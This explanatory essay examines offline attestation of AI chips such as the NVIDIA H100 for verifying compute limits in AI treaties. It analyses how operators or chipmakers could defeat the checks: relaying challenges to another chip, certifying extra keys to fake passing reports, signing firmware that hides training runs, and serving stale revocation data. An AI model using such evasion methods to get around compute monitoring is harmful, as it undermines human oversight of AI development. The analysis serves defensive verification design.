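# Offline-checkable certificates for AI chips and the trust they leave in the chipmaker

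## What does an offline check of a chip's certificate show?

In attestation, a computer chip produces a signed statement that identifies the chip, the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) it is running, and its settings. The chip signs with its own secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key in a certificate. In an offline check, the user verifies the statement and the certificate on their own computer, without contacting any service the manufacturer runs.

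Chipmakers developed attestation for AI chips for cloud customers. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented machine wants evidence that the machine is what the cloud company promised, and it usually trusts what the chipmaker says about the chip. Attestation would be harder to use for verifying an international agreement on AI. Suppose two rival states agree to cap the number of advanced chips they use to train large models, or to run those chips only with firmware that limits or logs certain kinds of work. The operator, who owns or runs the chips, might be a cloud company or a government laboratory. The verifier, who decides whether the operator is complying, might be an international inspectorate or the rival state.

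An inspector who walks through a data centre can count circuit boards but can't see their firmware, which an operator can change an hour after the visit. A verifier would want the chips themselves to attest, because thousands of them could send signed reports every day at little cost. The difficulty is that the chipmaker designs the chips, issues the certificates, and is probably under the jurisdiction of one of the two states, which can pressure it. An offline check needs nothing from the chipmaker at the time of checking. How much that helps depends on what the mathematics establishes, which is less than the word "certificate" suggests.

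### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a message, the signer combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed.

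The elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, is common in this kind of hardware. The signer and checker use the same curve and the same point G on it. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, meaning G added to itself d times under the curve's rule for adding points. Computing Q from d is quick, but recovering d from Q should be infeasible, and the scheme's security depends on that. To sign a message, the signer first condenses it into a number h with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The signer then picks a fresh random number k and publishes r, the x-coordinate of the point kG, and s = (h + rd)/k, with all the arithmetic done modulo the order of G. The checker computes (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, the sum equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its x-coordinate must match r. The checker uses only public values and doesn't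 need to contact the signer or the chipmaker, so the check can run on a laptop with no network connection.

A valid signature shows that the signer could use the private key that matches Q, but not who the signer was. A certificate is meant to identify the signer. It is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Checking it requires the issuer's public key, which may have its own certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up a certificate chain. The chain ends at the root key, the chipmaker's top signing key. No higher issuer can sign the root key's certificate, so it is signed with the root key itself. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so the verifier has to obtain the genuine root key beforehand, by a route it trusts, and keep it.

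Certificates can also become untrustworthy after they are issued, for instance when a private key leaks. The issuer then revokes the certificate, announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. The signature on a revoked certificate still verifies, so an offline check can detect a revocation only if the verifier already has it on file.

### From a key to a report on firmware

*An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) defines attestation as an operation by which one software environment proves that a specific program is running in specific hardware. The usual method is to hash the program as the machine loads it, which produces hashes called measurements. The device signs a list of these measurements, and the verifier compares it with the chipmaker's signed list of reference values, which are the measurements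 that approved firmware should produce. A match shows that the chipmaker has approved the reported measurements, but it does not show whether the firmware is any good.

An operator could cheat by recording a good report, installing different firmware and then replaying the recording. To block this, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the device must sign it along with the measurements. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which documents a networking unit in the company's GB200 systems, specifies a 256-bit nonce. That allows about 10^77 values, so an operator who had stockpiled a trillion old reports, each with a different nonce, would have a chance of around 1 in 10^65 of holding one that matches. According to the same document, the unit's own management controller generates a nonce by default if the caller supplies none. This would matter to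 an inspectorate, because an outsider cannot tell when a report was signed if the operator's equipment chose the nonce.

Attestation schemes also differ in whether they identify individual chips. Ménétrey and colleagues explain that a signature in Intel's EPID scheme identifies a group of signers but not which member signed. This protects privacy, but a treaty inspector trying to count processors could not tell whether a thousand signatures came from a thousand processors or from one. Each NVIDIA H100, by contrast, has its own identity.

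### The check on an NVIDIA H100

The H100 is a data-centre GPU, the type of processor on which most AI training runs. NVIDIA has published only part of the H100's security design, so much of the detail comes from outside the company. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used a server with eight H100s and assigned one to a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the server's owner can't read it. They extracted the certificates and reports by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's attestation tools and in its driver, the software through which the computer communicates with the GPU.

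The verifying program begins by collecting five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Driver, then replaced by the verifier's own copy | The root key itself |
| Model | Driver | Root key |
| Provisioner | Driver | Model-level key |
| Device Identity | GPU | Provisioner key |
| Attestation | GPU | The chip's device key |

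Each chip has its own private key, called the device key, which identifies it. Gu and colleagues report that on the H100 this key is stored in fuses set during manufacture and never changes. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key pair, so different firmware should produce a different pair. The device key signs a certificate for the public half of that pair and does not sign reports directly.

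Accepting most of the chain from the driver does no harm, even though the driver runs on a machine the operator owns, because a certificate is public data and any change to it breaks the signature. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a different arrangement for the ConnectX-9 network card, in which the device returns the complete chain. The upper three certificates are part of the device image, NVIDIA adds a fourth during manufacture, and the card generates the rest each time it starts. The check is equally strong under both arrangements.

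The verifier replaces the root certificate that the driver supplies with its own stored copy. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could invent a root key, use it to sign an invented model certificate, and continue down to a device key that didn't come from an NVIDIA factory. Each certificate in that chain would verify against the one above it. With the stored copy, the chain fails at the top because NVIDIA's real root key never signed the invented model certificate.

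With its own root in place, the program works upwards from the Device Identity Certificate, checking each signature with the public key in the certificate above. It also queries an NVIDIA server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Even the version that NVIDIA calls local does this. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's online revocation and reference-value services among the components. A fully offline check has to work without live revocation status from the server.

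The program then checks the report, which the GPU signs with its private attestation key, by verifying the signature with the public key in the Attestation Certificate. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of a measured component, and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose to measure only a set of components and registers that matter most for security. The hashes cover firmware and configuration, but not the AI model the customer is training. An agreement about training runs would therefore need firmware that itself limits or records them.

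The program then uses the version data to fetch two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the firmware that starts the card. The files have their own certificate chain, which the program again completes with a locally stored root. It then compares each measurement with the permitted values. If any measurement does not match, the program treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

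NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the conditions that the company's verification software reports on. The nonce in the report must match the one sent to the GPU. The certificate chain must belong to NVIDIA's hierarchy, with nothing expired or revoked, and the firmware identifier in the certificate must agree with the report. The signature must verify and the measurements must match. The software also reports whether the chip's debugging facilities are switched on, which matters to a verifier because debugging tools can expose a chip's internal state.

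### What follows from a pass

Take a verifier that holds the genuine root key, sent an unpredictable nonce and got back a report that passes. Reading the chain from the top, someone with the root key certified a model-level key, someone with the model-level key certified a provisioner key, and someone with the provisioner key certified this device key. Someone able to use the device key then certified the attestation key, and someone able to use the attestation key signed the report. The report contains the nonce, so the signing happened after the nonce went out. Put together:

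*Someone able to use a key that the chipmaker's hierarchy certified signed this report after the verifier sent the challenge.*

The signatures establish only that someone who knows the private key d signed the report. The equations used to check them contain a public key and a few numbers, so they can't show whether the signer is a chip, where it is, or how many copies of d exist. A pass also shows that the signed report lists approved measurements. Whether any chip is running the approved firmware depends on whether a genuine chip compiled that list, since a person with a certified key could have typed in the same hashes.

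This reasoning assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics.

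NVIDIA's chip signatures do not fall under that exemption. Every H100 has an elliptic-curve key pair. NVIDIA lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve for the GB200 networking unit, and the H100 may well use the same curve. Outside experts disagree about what the warning implies for P-384. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency told organisations to look out for elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concluded from this guidance in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or badly weakened, while P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less from the list because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the curve would probably appear there with or without a new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography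 Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other widespread signature scheme, is affected.

So the findings may apply to the signatures on AI chips, but there isn't enough public information to tell. If they do, anyone able to compute the root private key from the root public key could certify anything the chipmaker can. Adding a new root would not be enough because, as Hurst points out, forged certificates work against everyone who still trusts the old root, even if they also trust the new one. A verifier that kept accepting H100s under their present root would therefore remain vulnerable to forged certificates.

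### What does not follow

Even with perfect signatures, a pass does not show that the signer is a genuine chip. A public key from a real GPU and one generated on a laptop are both points on a curve, and the provisioner key can sign either. If the chipmaker certified the laptop's key, it would become an extra key, meaning a device key that has a valid certificate but belongs to no chip. The verifier's program would accept reports signed with that key.

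CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's evaluation of machines on Google's cloud, notes that Intel can re-sign attestation keys for its own processors, since the certificate chain stays valid no matter who submitted the report. The firm advises customers to check the measurements themselves and not rely solely on an attestation service's verdict. This helps guard against a service that misreports a result, but it does little against whoever holds the signing key, because they can also choose which measurements to put in the report.

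Passing the check also does not show that the signer is the chip in front of the inspector. When an inspector plugs a laptop into a server and sends a nonce, the server could forward the nonce over a network to an H100 in another city and return that chip's response. The check would still pass, because the certificates would be genuine, the signature valid and the nonce correct. The operator could do this without the chipmaker's help, using one compliant chip to respond for the inspected machine while that machine ran something else.

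A report signed with a key copy, meaning a second copy of the device's private key held outside the chip, is identical in form to one signed by the chip. Such a copy may have been made at the factory, depending on how the chipmaker makes device keys. Gu and colleagues infer, partly from NVIDIA's patents, that only one secure processor inside the H100 can read the device key, but this concerns access by other components of the same chip, not copies made at the factory. An operator might also extract the key from a finished chip. The threat model for the H100's security features excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package and probing the circuits, because they are difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That might deter a cloud company with customers to keep, but a state with a hundred thousand chips and a strong reason to cheat could accept destroying quite a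 few of them.

The last gap is that these checks can't reveal undeclared chips. Each check covers one key and happens only when someone connects a device and sends it a challenge. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and all of them pass, the verifier still doesn't know how many chips the chipmaker certified in total or where the others went. The operator could keep another 5,000 chips with valid certificates in a different building and leave them off the list, and the verifier's records would be the same as if those chips didn't exist.

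## Which of the chipmaker's roles end when the check is done locally?

Those gaps remain wherever the check runs. But the chipmaker also has powers that depend on taking part in each check, and a verifier can end some of them by running the check on its own computer. These powers are easiest to see when the chipmaker does the checking.

### When the chipmaker gives the verdict

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, or NRAS, is an online service that receives a device's evidence, compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed pass or fail, according to the licence terms of NVIDIA (2026). The customer's software only collects and sends the evidence. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks NRAS above the company's other options. The ranking makes sense for a customer that trusts NVIDIA, because the service should have the newest revocations and the customer has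 fewer chances to make a setup mistake. A state that suspects NVIDIA of helping its rival would probably reverse the ranking.

One worry for such a state is that the service could refuse to answer its inspectors, for example because a government with power over NVIDIA ordered it to. The inspectors would see much the same errors as in an ordinary outage. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, checks Intel processors itself but normally forwards GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel (2026) warns customers that if NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no result, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. It also advises them to supply an NRAS access key, since NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one.

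The service could also return a false verdict, passing a GPU whose measurements didn't match or failing one that complied. A verifier that receives only the signed verdict can't detect this. With NVIDIA's scheme, the verifier could keep the evidence and redo the comparison later, because anyone who has the GPU's report can read it. Intel's original scheme did not allow this later check.

Finally, the service could give two parties different answers. Intel's former service did this openly, for a harmless reason. When Intel fixed a security flaw, the service waited before marking unpatched machines "out of date", so that their owners had time to install the fix. Customers who wanted the stricter answer sooner could get it through an optional setting in the request (Intel, 2023). Two customers asking about the same machine on the same day could therefore get different answers, both signed by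 Intel. A dishonest operator could similarly vary the answers by customer, without publishing the rule.

A local check deals with all of this because the verifier runs the program that produces the verdict on its own machine, without needing the chipmaker's permission. The verifier can inspect the program or write its own, so nobody else can choose the result. Two verifiers with the same report, root key, data files and acceptance rules will reach the same verdict. If they disagree, they can compare these inputs to find the difference.

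Doing the check locally would leave an inspectorate worse off if the data centre's operator ran it instead of the chipmaker. In *OPERA*, Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019) take up Swami's earlier warning about collusion between the party being tested and the tester. An operator that also runs the verification service can run programs on machines that lack the security hardware and still report a pass.

### How Intel gave up its monopoly on checking

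Intel has already made this change with SGX, a processor feature that sets aside protected regions of memory called enclaves. In the original design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, an Intel-signed program on each machine, the quoting enclave, signed the report and then encrypted it with Intel's public key. The customer forwarded the report, which it couldn't read, to the Intel Attestation Service and got back a signed verdict. Only Intel could check the report. Intel also learned which customer was asking, which program it was checking and who had signed that program.

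Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) attributes the new scheme to consistent requests from large enterprises and service providers that wanted to build their own attestation systems. According to an Intel orientation guide, some ran networks that couldn't reach the internet, and some didn't want to outsource decisions about trust. Others had peer-to-peer applications that would suffer from relying on a single point of verification, or rules that conflicted with the anonymity of Intel's group signatures. Most of these commercial customers' reasons would also apply to an arms inspector.

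*Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel SGX* (2018), an Intel white paper by Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, describes the replacement, which uses standard public-key algorithms such as ECDSA. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the quoting enclave generates its own key pair, and a second enclave, supplied by Intel, signs the public key. The second enclave's own key derives from a secret in the processor's fuses, and Intel publishes a certificate for that key. Anyone with Intel's public key and the certificates can then verify a report on their own. The certificate identifies one particular machine, which Chen and colleagues consider a privacy problem, though a treaty inspector would want it. Customers may also write and sign their own quoting enclave, so this part of the reporting code no longer has to come from Intel.

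Intel shut down the old service on 2 April 2025, and its *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the ECDSA scheme as the only type of remote attestation that SGX now supports. In 2018 Intel had no plans to build a verification service on the new scheme. It has since built one, Trust Authority, but customers don't have to use it. TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, works similarly. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, any party can verify a TDX report and decide which checks to make.

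Intel still supplies the certificates, the revocation lists and the data showing which firmware versions are current. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that third-party checkers would have to keep fetching revocation lists from Intel, as they still do.

### What a local verifier still downloads

NVIDIA's local verifier also still needs reference values and revocation responses from the company. Intel's Trust Authority can now use a local verifier for GPUs instead of NRAS, but Intel says this replaces only the request for a verdict.

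It can be unclear what the reference values cover. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who could list the steps of the check still had to ask on NVIDIA's forum what the values measured.

To check for revocation, the verifier sends NVIDIA a query identifying one certificate, and NVIDIA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample answer for an H100-generation certificate that is valid for one day. The answer's signature uses ECDSA with the P-384 curve, so the current doubts about elliptic curves also apply to NVIDIA's revocation answers.

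Because NVIDIA's service answers queries about one certificate at a time, NVIDIA could tell one state that a certificate is "good" and another that it is "revoked". It can see which chip a query concerns, and its terms allow it to collect the asker's IP address. Intel's revocation lists make it harder to give states different answers, since each list is a single file covering many certificates, and two states can compare hashes of their copies. With NVIDIA's service, they would have to compare individual answers. If two answers about the same certificate for the same moment conflicted, the signatures would show that both came from NVIDIA's service.

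### What caching costs

A verifier can avoid contacting NVIDIA during a check by storing the data in advance. NVIDIA offers software for this called Trust Outpost, aimed partly at sites with no internet connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access requires an agreement with the company, so NVIDIA could decline to supply an inspectorate. The inspectorate might manage without Trust Outpost. In NVIDIA's published sample code for its local verifier, the addresses of the two data services are settings, which a user could presumably point at a home-made cache. Notes on a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, record that NVIDIA's reference-value server doesn't specify how long to keep a copy, so the user decides.

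Intel goes further and makes caching compulsory for production systems. Its verification data currently expires 30 days after download.

A verifier that relies on a cached copy can miss a later revocation until it refreshes the copy. Suppose it downloads data on 1 March that is valid for 30 days. On 3 March the chipmaker discovers that someone has extracted a chip's device key, and revokes the certificate. If the verifier next refreshes its copy on 31 March, it will accept reports signed with the stolen key for four weeks after the revocation. A one-day limit would shorten that gap to less than a day, but the verifier would then need a delivery every day, and the chipmaker could halt the whole system by missing one.

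News of flawed firmware can take even longer to arrive. By default, Intel publishes updated verification data about six to eight weeks after disclosing a flaw, although a verifier can request it as early as the day of disclosure. A verifier that keeps the default and refreshes its data every 30 days might treat vulnerable machines as up to date for about 12 weeks after disclosure.

Intel also describes how a data centre can delay loading new data to give itself time to install fixes, and Intel's verification library lets users accept expired data. These options are reasonable for a company checking its own servers, but in an inspection they would let an operator that controlled the cache hide a revocation by serving an older file. The chipmaker's signature prevents the operator from altering the file, but it remains valid on an old one. So the inspectorate needs its own cache, a clock it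 trusts and a strict limit on the age of the data.

A strict limit gives the chipmaker a delayed power to refuse. If it stopped publishing, the verifier would have to either reject every chip once the existing data expired or carry on without learning of later revocations. Verifiers could still recognise the chips' keys, because device certificates can last much longer than the supporting data. In a sample result that Intel publishes for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the device certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027.

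The chipmaker can also misuse revocation while publishing the list on schedule. It could leave a stolen key off the list, or revoke the certificates of compliant chips to make an operator appear to be cheating. A verifier can investigate a suspicious revocation before acting on it, but has no similar prompt to investigate when the chipmaker conceals a theft.

### The power to sign firmware

The verifier uses revocation data to decide which certificates to reject, while firmware signatures give the chipmaker influence over the chips themselves. An H100 loads only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature, and Red Hat (2026) says this check is meant to ensure that the device's owner hasn't tampered with the firmware. That helps an inspectorate, which is inspecting the owner, but it offers no protection against NVIDIA, which signs the firmware. NVIDIA also has regular opportunities to change firmware.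 Gu and colleagues found that it typically bundles firmware for one of the GPU's control processors with its driver releases.

An agreement might require chips to run firmware that logs large training runs. Someone who can sign both firmware and reference values could write a new version that omits certain runs from the log. A genuine chip would accept it because the signature is valid. The chip would measure the new firmware correctly, derive a new attestation key from the measurement and certify that key with its device key. The signer would also publish a reference-value file listing the new firmware's hash as approved. The verifier's program would then find a valid certificate chain, the right nonce and matching measurements, so the chip would pass.

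Every entry in that report is true. The chip is running firmware that the chipmaker has approved, and the deception is in what the firmware does. An offline check accepts the report just as an online one would, once the verifier has loaded the new reference values. This could happen without the chipmaker's consent, since a government could compel it to sign or a thief could steal the signing keys.

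A verifier can defend itself by drawing up its own list of acceptable measurements on a given date and rejecting everything else, regardless of what the chipmaker signs later. The new firmware in the example would then fail because its hash isn't on the list. If both states adopt the same list, the chipmaker also can't give them different reference values.

The drawback is that firmware and drivers need repairs. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 doesn't encrypt some of the control data it exchanges with its driver, so an attacker who controls the server might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. A verifier that froze its list before a flaw like this was fixed would require operators to run software with a known weakness. If it admits the fix, it has to trust the chipmaker about the new version. It could study each update before adding it to the list,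 but operators could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Fixing versions also works only if the code that takes the measurements reports them accurately. If the signer could replace that code too, the new code might list the old, approved hashes while the chip ran something else. The H100 has some defence against this, because it starts from boot code that nobody can change after manufacture, and its attestation key depends on its firmware. But NVIDIA supplies the boot code, and outsiders can't easily judge how much of the chip these measures protect. Gu and colleagues couldn't settle which of two on-chip processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's descriptions conflict and the firmware is closed.

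Reviewing the source code would address the problem more directly. Experts from both states would read the code, compile it themselves and check that the hash of the result matched the chip's measurement. This requires a build process that produces an identical file from the same source every time. Chen and colleagues, who built the OPERA system for SGX, published the source and compiled code of its enclaves so that outsiders could confirm what the programs do. But their security analysis assumes that this review succeeds, and they still had to rely on Intel for the secrets in the chips.

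NVIDIA has published its kernel drivers and attestation tools, but most of its other confidential-computing code is either inside the GPU or available only in compiled form. NVIDIA could show the source to selected reviewers under secrecy rules. They would have to repeat the work for every release, and a capable programmer can make a deliberate vulnerability look like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers also can't tell from the firmware's source code whether the circuits underneath behave as documented.

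On an Intel processor, a verifier that distrusts Intel's quoting enclave can at least supply its own. An H100 loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an inspectorate that wrote its own would still need NVIDIA to sign it.

### Live, periodic and one-time roles

The chipmaker's remaining roles date from manufacture, when it creates each chip's identity. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a data-analysis system, a user who checks locally still trusts Intel to store its certificate-signing keys securely and to use them only in the documented ways. Misuse of those signing keys could produce extra keys.

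Some machines need to be certified more than once. An Intel server has to register with Intel on first boot, and again after a processor swap or certain firmware updates, and Intel uses the registration to issue a certificate for the machine. An H100's device key never changes, so one certificate can last for the chip's life.

The table sorts the chipmaker's roles by when it performs them. It compares NVIDIA's default local verifier with an offline check that uses stored data.

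| Chipmaker's role | Timing | Default local verifier | Offline check with stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a chip passes | Live | Removed | Removed |
| Answering revocation queries during a check | Live | Remains | Removed |
| Sending reference values during a check | Live | Remains | Removed |
| Signing new revocation data | Periodic | Remains | Remains |
| Signing reference values for new firmware | Periodic | Remains | Remains, unless the verifier fixes its own list |
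| Signing new firmware | Periodic | Remains | Remains, though a fixed list limits which versions pass |
| Designing the chip and its permanent boot code | One-time | Remains | Remains |
| Creating the root key | One-time | Remains | Remains |
| Giving each chip its device key and certificate | One-time for an H100 | Remains | Remains |

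## Can the chipmaker certify keys that belong to no real chip?

Yes, and certifying each such key takes one signature. A chipmaker normally certifies a device key during provisioning, the manufacturing step in which a chip gets its key and certificate. But someone with access to a provisioner key could make an extra key pair on a laptop, sign a certificate for the public key and keep the private key in a file.

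### From an extra key to a passing report

A program that holds an extra key can imitate every step of an H100's attestation. It generates an attestation key pair and signs the public half with the extra key, as the GPU does at start-up. When the verifier's nonce arrives, the program fills the report's 64 records with approved hashes, which it can copy from the reference-value files NVIDIA distributes to verifiers. It then adds the nonce and signs the report. The report passes because its chain is complete up to the genuine root key and its measurements match the reference values.

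The certificates don't reveal how many of them exist. To check one, a verifier needs only that certificate and the issuer's public key, and neither shows what else the issuer has signed. Certificates carry serial numbers, but the issuer chooses them and can leave gaps. A verifier therefore can't tell whether a provisioner key has signed 10,000 certificates or 10,100.

Gloria Z (2026) considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Gloria Z argues that anyone who can use a chip's key, or certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discuss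 attacks in which researchers obtained the keys of real processors and could then produce reports that passed the standard checks. A chipmaker can get the same ability without an attack by certifying an extra key.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, reach a similar conclusion from the point of view of someone with secrets to protect. They point out that attestation's design doesn't prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid reports, which would let them add a fake device to a network of real ones, perhaps undetected. They add that the colluders couldn't necessarily read data inside a genuine machine already running. This would reassure a hospital whose records were on that machine, but it does little for an arms inspector, who relies on the reports themselves.

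Gloria Z allows one exception to the need for trust, a physically unclonable function, which is a circuit that derives a secret from tiny random variations in the silicon. The key then comes from the chip itself, and nobody has to install it. That could help against copied keys, but it doesn't obviously help against extra keys. A remote verifier still sees only a public key and a certificate saying the key came from such a circuit, and the chipmaker could sign the same certificate for a key made on a laptop.

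The post also suggests involving more keys to spread trust over more parties. AI servers already offer a version of this, because the main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, can attest alongside the GPU. But software on the main processor uses the same NVIDIA certificate to check whether a GPU is genuine, so a program with an extra key could impersonate a GPU there too. All three companies are also based in the United States, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relied only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

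### Who holds the signing keys

People outside the chipmaker's leadership may also be able to sign certificates. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes who certifies the security chip in the company's switch trays (networking units). A central service manages the root key, and NVIDIA keeps the second-level key at its headquarters. The third-level keys belong to the provisioning facilities and sign the device certificates directly. Each manufacturing facility has several third-level keys.

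The document doesn't cover GPUs, but the H100's chain has a provisioner certificate in the same position, directly above the device, so NVIDIA may well use a similar arrangement. If so, a factory employee with the right access could certify extra keys, and so could a government that controlled the site. NVIDIA's headquarters might never find out, so even a sincere assurance from the company that it had issued no extra keys would be only as reliable as its control over every site.

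Factory keys are also awkward to revoke. If NVIDIA discovered that someone had misused one, it could revoke the certificate for that provisioner key, but this would disable every genuine chip the key had certified along with the extra keys. To spare the genuine chips, NVIDIA would need to know which certificates were false. A careful forger would also prefer a factory key to the root key because a certificate signed with an existing factory key looks routine. Someone with the root key could create a new branch of the hierarchy, but a verifier might notice an intermediate certificate it had never seen before.

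### What 100 extra keys are worth

Suppose an operator owns 10,000 chips, and the rival state knows this from sales records. Under the agreement, every chip must run firmware that logs large training runs. The operator declares all 10,000 but moves 100 of them to another building, where they run the chipmaker's ordinary firmware without the log. A program with 100 extra keys answers in their place, and signing is quick enough for it to run on one ordinary server. The verifier receives passing reports from 10,000 different device keys, as it expected.

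At 10^15 operations a second each, the 100 chips perform 10^17 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z makes the same rough calculation for a data centre of this size and takes the 10^24 figure from MIRI's proposed treaty, where it is the "strict threshold". The 1% in that calculation stands for any computing that the reports don't cover, and extra keys are one way to leave that much computing unreported.

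The estimate assumes the chips run at full speed, but training runs usually achieve less. At 40% of full speed, the operator would need about 290 days. The time falls in proportion to the number of extra keys, so 1,000 extra keys would cut it to 29 days at the same efficiency. The fraud would be hard to see in the totals, since 99% of the chips would be genuine and compliant.

Extra keys are useful to the operator only because the rival state, as verifier, expects a particular number of chips. If it had no idea how many the operator owned, the operator could declare 9,900 and leave the other 100 off the list without the chipmaker's help. So the more accurate a verifier's independent count of chips, the more an operator can gain from extra keys.

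The web adopted public certificate logs after issuers signed fraudulent certificates. A similar log of every certificate the chipmaker issues would give verifiers a total to compare with production figures, but the entry for a key that belongs to no real chip could look like any other.

### Trusting the certificates once

A verifier can reduce its exposure through enrolment, which relies on the chipmaker's certificates only at the start. On an agreed date, the verifier challenges every declared chip, checks each certificate chain as usual and copies the device public keys onto its own list. From then on, it accepts only reports that trace back to a key on that list, whatever else the chipmaker certifies. At about 100 bytes a key, a list of 10,000 keys would be roughly a megabyte.

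Data-centre companies are developing tools for something close to this, for their own reasons. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets standards for data-centre hardware, describes how an operator can issue its own certificates for the devices it buys. Employees of AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom contributed to it. A large operator buys hardware from many vendors and wants to check it all against one root key. It also wants to be safe if someone later breaks into a vendor's signing system. The draft says an operator still has to trust the vendor's certificates when it issues its own, but calls this trust "point-in-time". If the vendor's system is compromised a year later, the operator can still rely on devices it has already certified.

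In the draft, the data centre's operator typically issues the certificates. In an arms inspection the operator is the party under suspicion, so the inspectorate would have to issue them instead. The design allows this because a device can carry certificates from several issuers at once, each with its own root key. Two rival states could each certify the same chip and check its reports separately.

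CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* shows the procedure on devices that use Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip designers can build into their products. The device has separate slots for certificates from the vendor, the owner and a tenant. The vendor fills its slot in advance, and nobody can change it afterwards. An owner goes through roughly these steps:

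1. Ask the device for an attestation and check it against the vendor's certificate.
2. Ask which other identity keys the device has, and choose one.
3. Send a nonce and receive a signed request to certify that key.
4. Check the request, sign a certificate for the key and install it in the owner's slot.
5. Use the new certificate for later attestations.

A program with an extra key could pass all of these steps. It would pass the first because the vendor's hierarchy certified its key. It could then generate a second key pair, claim it as another of the device's identity keys and sign the request. As a result, the inspectorate would issue its own certificate to a program on a server. That certificate would keep working even if the chipmaker later confessed and revoked the extra key, unless the inspectorate also removed it from its own list.

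Enrolment does set a deadline. If the list closes on 1 March, an extra key that the chipmaker certifies on 2 March is useless. A government that starts pressuring the chipmaker in April can't add anything to the list, and neither can a thief who steals a provisioner key in May. In the example, the operator would have needed its 100 extra keys by the day of enrolment, before it knew how closely the verifier would check. It is therefore better to enrol early, ideally before anyone has much reason to cheat. But the dates on the certificates can't show whether the verifier was early enough, because the chipmaker writes them and could put an old date on a new key's certificate.

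The deadline also has to allow for ordinary maintenance, because chips fail and operators replace them. If a data centre replaced 5% of 10,000 chips a year, the verifier would have to enrol 500 new keys, relying for each one on the chipmaker's certificate at that time. The verifier could keep the total fixed by removing one old key for every new one. But the operator could report a working chip as broken, enrol an extra key as its replacement and divert the working chip.

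Some manufacturers' keys don't last long enough to enrol. The key that signs an AMD processor's reports is unique to one chip and one firmware version, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), so a security update produces a new one. Sakurai faced this problem when designing a system in which organisations certify their own machines, and chose to certify a permanent chip identifier, which AMD includes in the report and Intel in the processor's certificate, and to leave the keys to the vendors. This works well against outsiders who relay reports from another machine. But it removes most of the protection that enrolment gave against the chipmaker, because after every update the verifier again relies on the chipmaker to say which key goes with which identifier. The chipmaker could, for example, certify a laptop's key under an identifier already on the list.

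The H100 avoids this difficulty because its device key never changes, so a verifier can enrol that key and keep it for the life of the chip. The verifier also doesn't need NVIDIA to support the new certificate slots, since it can store the public keys on its own computer.

The Open Compute draft also lets an issuer do the opposite and certify a key that depends on the firmware, so that the certificate stops matching if the firmware changes. An inspectorate might like this because it ties a chip to an approved firmware version. But each approved update would then require a new enrolment, which might mean trusting the chipmaker's certificates again.

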